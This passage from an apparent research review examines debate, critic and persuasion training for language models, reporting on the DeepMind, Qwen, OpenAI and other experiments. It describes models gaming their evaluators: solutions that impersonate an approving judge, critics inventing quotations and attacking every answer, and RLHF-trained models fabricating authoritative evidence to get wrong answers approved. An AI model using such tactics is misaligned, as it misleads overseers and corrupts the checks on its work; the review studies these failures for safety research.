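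Telling a judge to be sceptical can cause new errors. One Qwen judge was told to look for an input that would make a program fail. The program was correct, but the judge claimed it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line above the supposed bug prevented this. The proposer and the critic had both described the code correctly, but the judge overruled them.

### Selecting the most convincing answers

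Picking the best of several drafts imitates training with little compute. When Kenton and colleagues had debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts, the debaters became more persuasive, but verdicts did not become significantly more accurate. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* measures proposal accuracy instead, which is closer to what trainers want to improve.

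For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Qwen3.6-35B judged whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score. The researchers then calculated the results for a proposer that draws n solutions at random and submits the highest-scoring one.

If the solutions are ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to 50, the chance of submitting the one with rank r is (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. The highest-scoring solution has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Increasing n shifts the proposer towards solutions the judge scores highly, as training would. The same method lets the critic choose the critique that most reduces the proposer's score.

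The main experiment used 28 questions from three areas. On the ten programming questions without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered proposal accuracy. This judge hacking appeared without any change to the model's parameters. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same selection raised proposal accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval isn't always harmful.

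Adding a critic to the programming questions reduced the judge's approval and raised proposal accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean proofs. Rebuttals may have mattered more here than in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's experiments because the critic here was not allowed to concede, which gave the proposer more false objections to answer.

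Choosing harsher critiques made no measurable difference overall. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little. If this holds, trainers could get much of the benefit from a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment considers the question open because its estimates were noisy and selecting critiques may have been too weak for an improved critic to matter.

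One of the post's own examples shows how a partly false argument can produce a correct verdict. The question asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer's formula is wrong. The strongest critique tests the formula on a centre with two neighbours, where it gives 6, and puts the true answer at 4. This critique reduces the proposer's score to zero. But the true answer is 5: one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the second. The post describes the critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this input, but the judge rewarded the critique despite its miscalculation.

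### What untrained debaters can show about training

These experiments test current models in roles they have had little or no practice with. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this may put a debater at a disadvantage when it has to defend a wrong answer. Training that rewards only winning could remove that disadvantage.

The critic's behaviour may change even more. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge had largely adopted the critic's opinion. This works well while the critic is free to agree with a correct answer, but a judge that followed a zero-sum critic as closely could reject correct answers too.

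Selecting drafts also treats each question separately, so if a confident opening sentence helps with one answer, the procedure doesn't learn to use it on the next. Reinforcement learning can turn that opening into a habit that works on thousands of questions, and Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect such general tricks.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that current models are better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, and that some training in judging would make them better judges.

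Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training, so these experiments are most useful for ruling out weak designs before a training run. A design with good theoretical guarantees can still fail in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents trained on a prover-estimator game learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

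## Training runs in which debaters compete for the judge's verdict

Training a debater on a judge's verdicts can teach it tactics that an untrained model would rarely use. In the training runs of 2023 and 2024, researchers assigned each debater an answer and tested whether judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In two experiments from 2026, the proposer found its own answer, so researchers could also measure how accurate its proposals were. None of the teams graded the arguments systematically, so the results are only indirect evidence about the justifications.

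### Early runs with assigned answers

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, and neither saw the other's argument. Software marked the genuine quotations, and the judge was told to trust only those.

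The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The winner received the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser received the negative of that amount. This difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the winner gained about 1.4 if the judge was 80% sure of the winner's answer and 4.6 if it was 99% sure. A debater could therefore increase its reward by making an already convinced judge even more certain.

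Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well, using the correct answers. On 500 held-out questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that read no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures are averages over the same debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make its verdicts more accurate. When one debater was much stronger than the other, accuracy fell sharply, though less so with the trained judge.

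Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find a benefit from training the debaters. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without this training, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases. They did not train the judge any further while they trained the debaters.

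The method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and adjusts it to favour the better one. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each and scored the speech by the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, regardless of which answer was correct. They multiplied the difference between the scores by 7 and used a logistic function to convert the result into a target probability of preferring one speech to the other. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 60%, the target was to prefer the first with a probability of about 67%.

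After training, debaters won 67% of their matches against other versions of themselves, up from 31%, and judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its verdicts were no more accurate.

To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate conditions. The figures are averages over all stages of training:

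| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, in separate sessions, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge reading both sides. The consultants in the third row were trained without an opponent and never saw each other's speeches, yet the judge did almost as well as with a debate. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Refutation, which is central to the theory, seems to have contributed very little.

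Having an opponent may have mattered more during training. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches was repeated from their first. The researchers also tried the arguments on GPT-4o, which hadn't served as the judge in training. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tactics that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

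More quotation improves a justification, but a debater can still use a genuine quotation to argue for a false claim. In one transcript, a fully trained debater argued that a family in the story were missionaries. It claimed that the text explicitly said so, and quoted a character who looked forward to building a community and having lots of babies. The software could confirm that the quoted words were in the story, but not that they were relevant to the claim.

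### The Google DeepMind experiment

If the experimenters choose the answer, training can only change how well a model argues for it. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the proposer work out its own answer, so it could lose the debate by getting the answer wrong. They used competition mathematics, where they could check every final answer.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that played both roles, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Training repeated the following steps:

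1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some of its reward.
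5. The update makes the better solutions and the better critiques more likely. The judge doesn't change.

Each update compares several outputs, so the trainers picked one turn of the debate at random, generated everything before it once, and sampled several versions of that turn. They then played each debate to the end and compared the rewards. About half of each batch trained the proposer and the rest trained the critic, and both halves updated the same parameters.

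They compared this with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge read the solution alone. In the other, RLVR, a program compared the final answer with the answer key. All runs except RLVR used the key only to measure progress.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

RLVR's score of 77.3 is roughly the best that training could achieve with perfect verdicts. Without a critic, the judge's errors lowered the score by 4.7 points, to 72.6. Adding the critic raised it to 74.7, recovering 2.1 points, or about 45% of the gap.

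That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single RLVR run, whose confidence interval extends down to 75.9%. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the same two-point gain would be about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three without a critic, and put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%. They say this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate seems likely to have a small advantage.

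### Accuracy after the peak

Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell later in training, even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps.

On a task with no answer key, trainers can't see when accuracy peaks. They see the reward rising, which looks like a good reason to continue. If they keep the model from the end of the run, a method whose accuracy peaks briefly and then falls gives them a worse model than one whose accuracy levels off slightly below that peak. The two-point gain in peak accuracy compares the runs as if each could be stopped at the right moment, so it understates debate's practical advantage. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the trainers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

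Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's usefulness with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they have no relation to it. If the judge accepts A right answers and B wrong ones, and rejects C right answers and D wrong ones, then:

MCC = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D))

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is 85% accurate, with an MCC of 0.58. If the policy then learns to make almost every answer convincing, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its accuracy would drop only to 75%, but its MCC would drop to 0.08, and the reward would contain almost no information about which answers were right. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

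Tricks for convincing the judge also transferred well to new problems. Reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones with RLVR, but the gap was smaller with a model judge. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy hacked the judge faster. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a fairly small number of prompts where bluffing works could teach a policy to bluff in general. That would be a serious concern for justifications, since a confident tone can be used equally well to defend any action.

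### Tactics with and without a critic

Without an opponent, the policy learned to write the judge's approval into its own solutions. About 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the absent critic by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch a colleague hears that letter 8 is finished and wonders which letters the secretary might type that afternoon and in what order. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives before the afternoon's typing starts. Each of the first seven letters is then either finished or still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

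But letter 9 might arrive later, or the secretary might have typed it already. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the afternoon's order, plus the case in which it's already typed, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 possible piles gives 704. The proposer never defended its assumption. Its solution included an imaginary critic who found no flaws, an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and a comment that this was an "easy win". The real judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

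As training without a critic continued, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's parameters never changed, but the solutions changed in a way that made it check them less.

With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one case described by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and gave a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this within its 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer. In another case, the proposer correctly found both solutions to an equation, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself about a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

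In most runs, the critic was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it hardly ever conceded. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Training rewarded the critic for rejecting solutions, and the instruction to be honest made no lasting difference.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that training might cycle, with debaters forgetting how to expose lies once nobody told any. To check for this, the DeepMind team played proposers from different stages of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. They found no clear sign of cycles. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%. Both stopped improving before the policy reached the RLVR ceiling, and the team doesn't know why.

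### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Such a judge can rarely solve the problem itself, so it must rely more on the debaters. Without a critic, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge. One critique helped, and letting the proposer reply helped more. With a reply, proposals were nearly as accurate as they had been with the normal judge and a critic. Adding a reply had not improved accuracy with the normal judge.

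The debates were not very good. The critic often bluffed, made up quotations from the solution, or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer answered in bold type and capitals. In one of the better exchanges, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming any error, and the proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct. The judge sided with the proposer, whose final answer was right. A rebuttal like this may stop the judge from accepting an empty objection, but it gives the judge little reason to believe the solution.

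In another set of runs, the proposer was told to hide a subtle mistake in a convincing solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. In one attempt, it ruled out every case it tried and then answered 1,024 anyway. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, and peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs. When the critic facing the weakened judge was also told to mislead, it kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy still recovered.

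The team says that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. That depends on the proposer being able to change its answer, which it couldn't do if trainers fixed an agent's action in advance and rewarded only its defence. Instructions in a prompt are also a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

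Several simpler remedies failed:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than showing it one.
- Making the proposer number its steps and keep each one short reduced peak accuracy, which then fell more sharply.
- In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic.

The last result conflicts somewhat with Arcadia Alignment's finding that selecting harsher critiques added little, which suggested that an untrained critic might be enough. The DeepMind result is more relevant to training because it comes from actual training runs, where the proposer has time to adapt to a critic that never changes, whereas Arcadia Alignment tested selection among drafts. However, the DeepMind team gives few details of those runs.

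### When the critic hacks the judge

All the successful debate runs limited the length of critiques. In earlier runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic exploited that. According to the team's blog post, accuracy then collapsed. That would happen if the critic persuaded the judge to reject correct and incorrect solutions equally often, leaving the proposer with nothing to learn from.

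Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless trainers restrict the players. The word limit is a crude restriction because it stops the critic from wearing the judge down with long arguments but also prevents a careful explanation of a subtle error. With a limit of 150 words, the critic already became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though proposal accuracy held up.

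In a concurrent experiment discussed in the same paper, critics hacked the judge while the proposals got better. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated problems from MATH, an easier dataset, with the small Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Proposal accuracy rose higher than in consultancy but less than under RLVR, while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

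Proposals can still improve under such a judge as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones, as in the earlier calculation with a critic that attacks everything.

DeepMind's experiment used harder problems and a more capable judge than the Qwen experiment, and it limited critiques to 150 words, while the Qwen critic could write several hundred. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems at the start of training. They think this is why the other researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems harder. Some of the policy's improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. The reported Qwen results also come from a single run of each design, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

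The Qwen team said its critic misled the judge because of the rules of the game, under which the critic gained only from rejections and always spoke last. DeepMind's critic had the same two advantages, and it also misled the judge when it had no word limit. The experiments show that a critic trained to win will mislead a judge when it can. However, unrestrained critics ruined the proposer's accuracy in DeepMind's preliminary runs but not in the Qwen runs, and nobody has yet varied the judge, the length limit and the difficulty of the problems separately to find out why.

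A further DeepMind experiment suggests that the critic's ability to find errors wasn't the main limit. The team kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic to learn from. In the same way, a judge could accept an agent's false justification even if the critic had recognised it as false.

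### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which the critic gives probabilities for the proposer's subclaims instead of picking one to attack. They presented the results at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The models debated questions about long stories. Guan and Hou started with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and used a separate copy for each role.

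Each debate started with a claim about the story and ended with a smaller claim, and larger models voted on whether that smaller claim was true. The critic was trained to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it assigned to a claim and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. If it assigns 0.9 to a true claim, its penalty is 0.01, whereas a critic that always assigns 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. The proposer was trained by reinforcement learning, with a further penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

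Training produced almost no improvement. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its probabilities often stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the story. The proposer's reward was mostly negative. Its subclaims became less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, so checking the last one revealed little about the original answer. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better.

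Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn from this kind of training. That explanation goes further than their evidence. The proposer hardly changed its outputs during training, so it never came close to the skilled play that the theorem assumes. Small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts could explain the failure just as well. Guan and Hou also say that the results do not refute the theory, and that they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. The experiment does show that a proposer has to be able to divide a claim sensibly before it can learn anything from a reward for exposing the critic's mistakes.

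### If the justification is what we want

The DeepMind team argues that a critic that lies is acceptable because developers keep only the proposer's first response. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case.

This is a reasonable position for a maths problem. The critic's lies can change how often a right answer wins but not which answer is right, and the researchers can use the answer key to check that the proposals are improving. Still, the critic demanded, often in capitals, that the judge reject solutions because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, and the researchers list this as a problem for future work.

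The defence is much weaker if people want the justification itself. The proposer's first response justifies its answer with a worked solution, but the researchers instructed the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and they measured only that. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Their partly automated reading of transcripts suggests that the critic made the proposer's solutions more honest in style, but it does not show how many of the steps were valid.

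A critic that attacks everything would also affect what the agent writes in its justifications. Suppose the coding agent has changed a test for good reason and explains, "The specification now requires rounding up, but I haven't checked whether other code relies on the old value." The critic quotes only the second half and calls the change reckless, and the judge rejects it. Over many updates, the agent could learn to leave out the admission. The developer would then miss the information they most needed, whereas overconfidence doesn't make a maths answer any less correct. The same pressure might also help, because an agent that expects a false accusation about the specification has a reason to quote the relevant line in advance. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

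Throwing away the critic's text doesn't undo the critic's training either. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer and the critic share their parameters, so the model that developers would deploy has spent about half its training learning to win as a critic. With the weakened judge, winning included inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues warn in their blog post that if training often rewards an agent for subverting what its user wants, the agent may come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means. The team didn't test whether rewarding bluffs in one role makes a model less honest in another. Using separate parameters would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

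People also ask follow-up questions. If a developer challenges the agent's explanation, the agent's reply, which corresponds to the rebuttal that DeepMind discards, matters as much as its first response. In the runs with the weakened judge, the proposer turned to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Hadfield's proposal depends on models taking part in this kind of exchange, giving reasons and responding to other people's. A model trained to make false objections whenever they work would be a poor participant, even if its first answers had improved.

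Some of the dishonesty looks fairly easy to prevent. The experiments with hidden stories used software to check quotations, and a similar check could catch a critic that makes up lines from the proposer's solution. It wouldn't catch a misleading interpretation of a genuine line, as in the case of the supposed missionaries. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and assessing the results with a more powerful judge that is kept out of the training. That judge could grade the justifications as well as the answers. This would be a sensible next experiment, but a high score would still partly reflect how well the arguments persuaded another model.

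## Training runs that reward persuasion without an opponent

In ordinary RLHF, nobody has a reason to point out what is wrong with a model's answer. The DeepMind runs without a critic showed what this can lead to when a model judges answers to mathematics problems. Other researchers have used people, or models playing people, as the audience, and some examined the arguments as well as the answers.

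### Wrong answers that people approve

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, in the hope that people will approve those answers and that the answers they approve will be correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether both hopes hold. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

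For the questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected from people rating arguments about such passages, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its task and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests.

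Experienced readers and students with programming experience then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
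|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements from Khan and colleagues | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much better the model became at getting the same failures accepted. The evaluators worked just as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

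Training changed the model's arguments for wrong answers in several ways. The model had already invented evidence before training, some of it irrelevant or nonsensical, but afterwards the invented evidence looked authoritative. Asked about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model invented economic statistics for Britain and Australia, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which let evaluators catch the error. After training, it defended the same option throughout, so evaluators lost that clue. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

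The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the untrained model's failed the first one. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests clearly encourages this kind of failure, but the model never saw the evaluators' tests during training.

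The question-answering result is harder to generalise because the model may not have seen the passage it was arguing about. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the two options as the model's input. If the model couldn't read the passage, inventing evidence would have been an easier way to earn reward than it is for a model that can quote. However, the programming model received the full problem, and its correctness didn't improve either.

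Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded only correct outputs. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. But the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". The reward did not depend on the explanations, so training did not favour better ones.

The researchers tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the model trained by RLHF, although this kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. Probes that detect deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

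### Customers, voters and readers

Hadfield's proposal would take its reward from a community instead of a single rater. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to testing a reward from a social audience. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source.

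For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who each decided which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message most characters preferred. The figures below come from a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict what each character would think of the two messages. GPT-4o checked 1,024 new messages per task against their sources, looking for deceptive descriptions in the sales task and for numbers that were not in the source in the other two.

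| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model won more often and made more false or unsupported claims. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

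The paper's abstract makes these effects look larger and more consistent than they are. It reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but this is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, about three more pitches in 1,024. Repeated checks of the same model differed by more than that. The abstract pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in false claims. The clearest result is Qwen's on social media, where flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49.

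El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. The first set of characters had short biographies, and some came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The second had only an age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home. Training raised the win rates again, but on average the rate of unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't change. Deceptive sales pitches and populist language became more common with both audiences. The faults that a community's reward encourages may therefore depend on who is in the community, which is a reason to test any such reward on the actual community.

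People also preferred the trained version of Llama's sales pitches, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its win rate with the simulated customers. They saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't know which claims were invented. El and Zou suggest that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims, but didn't train on real users' choices.

The models learned from only one round of winning messages. Reinforcement learning, which would keep adapting them to the audience, could have a larger effect.

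Learning to predict the audience's thoughts slightly raised the average win rate in all three tasks but did not make the messages more accurate overall. Hadfield wants models to predict how a community will react to what they do, but in this experiment a narrow version of that skill mainly helped models win.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversation

People who doubt a justification usually ask questions, but a campaign statement is a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations in which almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on a political issue. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with those of a control group. A model with web search rated the accuracy of about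 467,000 factual claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

To make models more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a human listener's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one based on its predictions. The persuader's parameters didn't change, so this method selects among drafts, as in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. The team also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations.

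| What changed | Extra persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Selecting for persuasion made claims less accurate, while imitating successful conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The largest drop in accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so this drop isn't evidence about the effect of rewarding persuasion in particular.

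The most effective instruction told models to supply facts and evidence. It beat a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.3 points, and also beat instructions to use moral appeals or storytelling. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The models don't seem to have persuaded people by saying false things. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of false claims predicted nothing further once the researchers controlled for the total. The models apparently ran short of accurate claims and added false ones.

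If falsehood is a by-product of persuasion, a trainer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasiveness, and training would give the policy little incentive to resist the penalty. But the by-product can be large. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combination therefore produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

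*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations. Checks that work well enough on human lawyers and salespeople may therefore be too weak for a model rewarded for winning approval.

### Explanations for false headlines

Danry and colleagues tested explanations more directly, although they didn't train a model. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people each made about 20 judgements of news headlines with help from an AI system. The system was either honest or deceptive, and it either only labelled a headline as true or false or also explained why.

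False labels were more persuasive when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because a deceptive explanation can use any reason that sounds good, while an honest one is limited to the available evidence.

If a model had been rewarded for how far its explanations changed readers' beliefs, the readers in Danry's study would have given higher rewards to the deceptive explanations than to the honest ones. Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers more convincing, but Danry's result suggests that in some settings judges favour deceptive explanations even before training. Trainers could check for this with little effort before a run begins by comparing how often their judges accept honest and deceptive justifications.

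### A judge trained on misleading solutions

Rewarding persuasion can make justifications easier to check if the trainers also control for correctness and keep improving the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call the proposer a "prover" and the judge a "verifier". Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the judge was pretrained with about a thousandth of the proposer's compute.

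The team first trained a proposer only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not guarantee a usable justification, even when the answers are correct.

The prover-verifier game adds a judge and a second role for the proposer. Each round has two stages:

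1. The judge learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Its examples include solutions from the proposers of earlier rounds.
2. The proposer trains by reinforcement learning against this judge. A prompt assigns it to be either helpful, with a reward for solutions that are convincing and correct, or "sneaky", with a reward for solutions that are convincing and wrong.

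The reward for a solution depends on v, the judge's score minus the average score for the proposer's other attempts at the problem in the same role. If v is positive, the reward is v when the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1. Suppose that in the helpful role, a correct solution scores 2 points above the average and a wrong one scores 1 point above it. The correct solution earns 2 and the wrong one earns −1. With the same values of v in the sneaky role, they would earn −2 and 1. This rule penalises a helpful proposer for a convincing mistake, which RLHF would reward.

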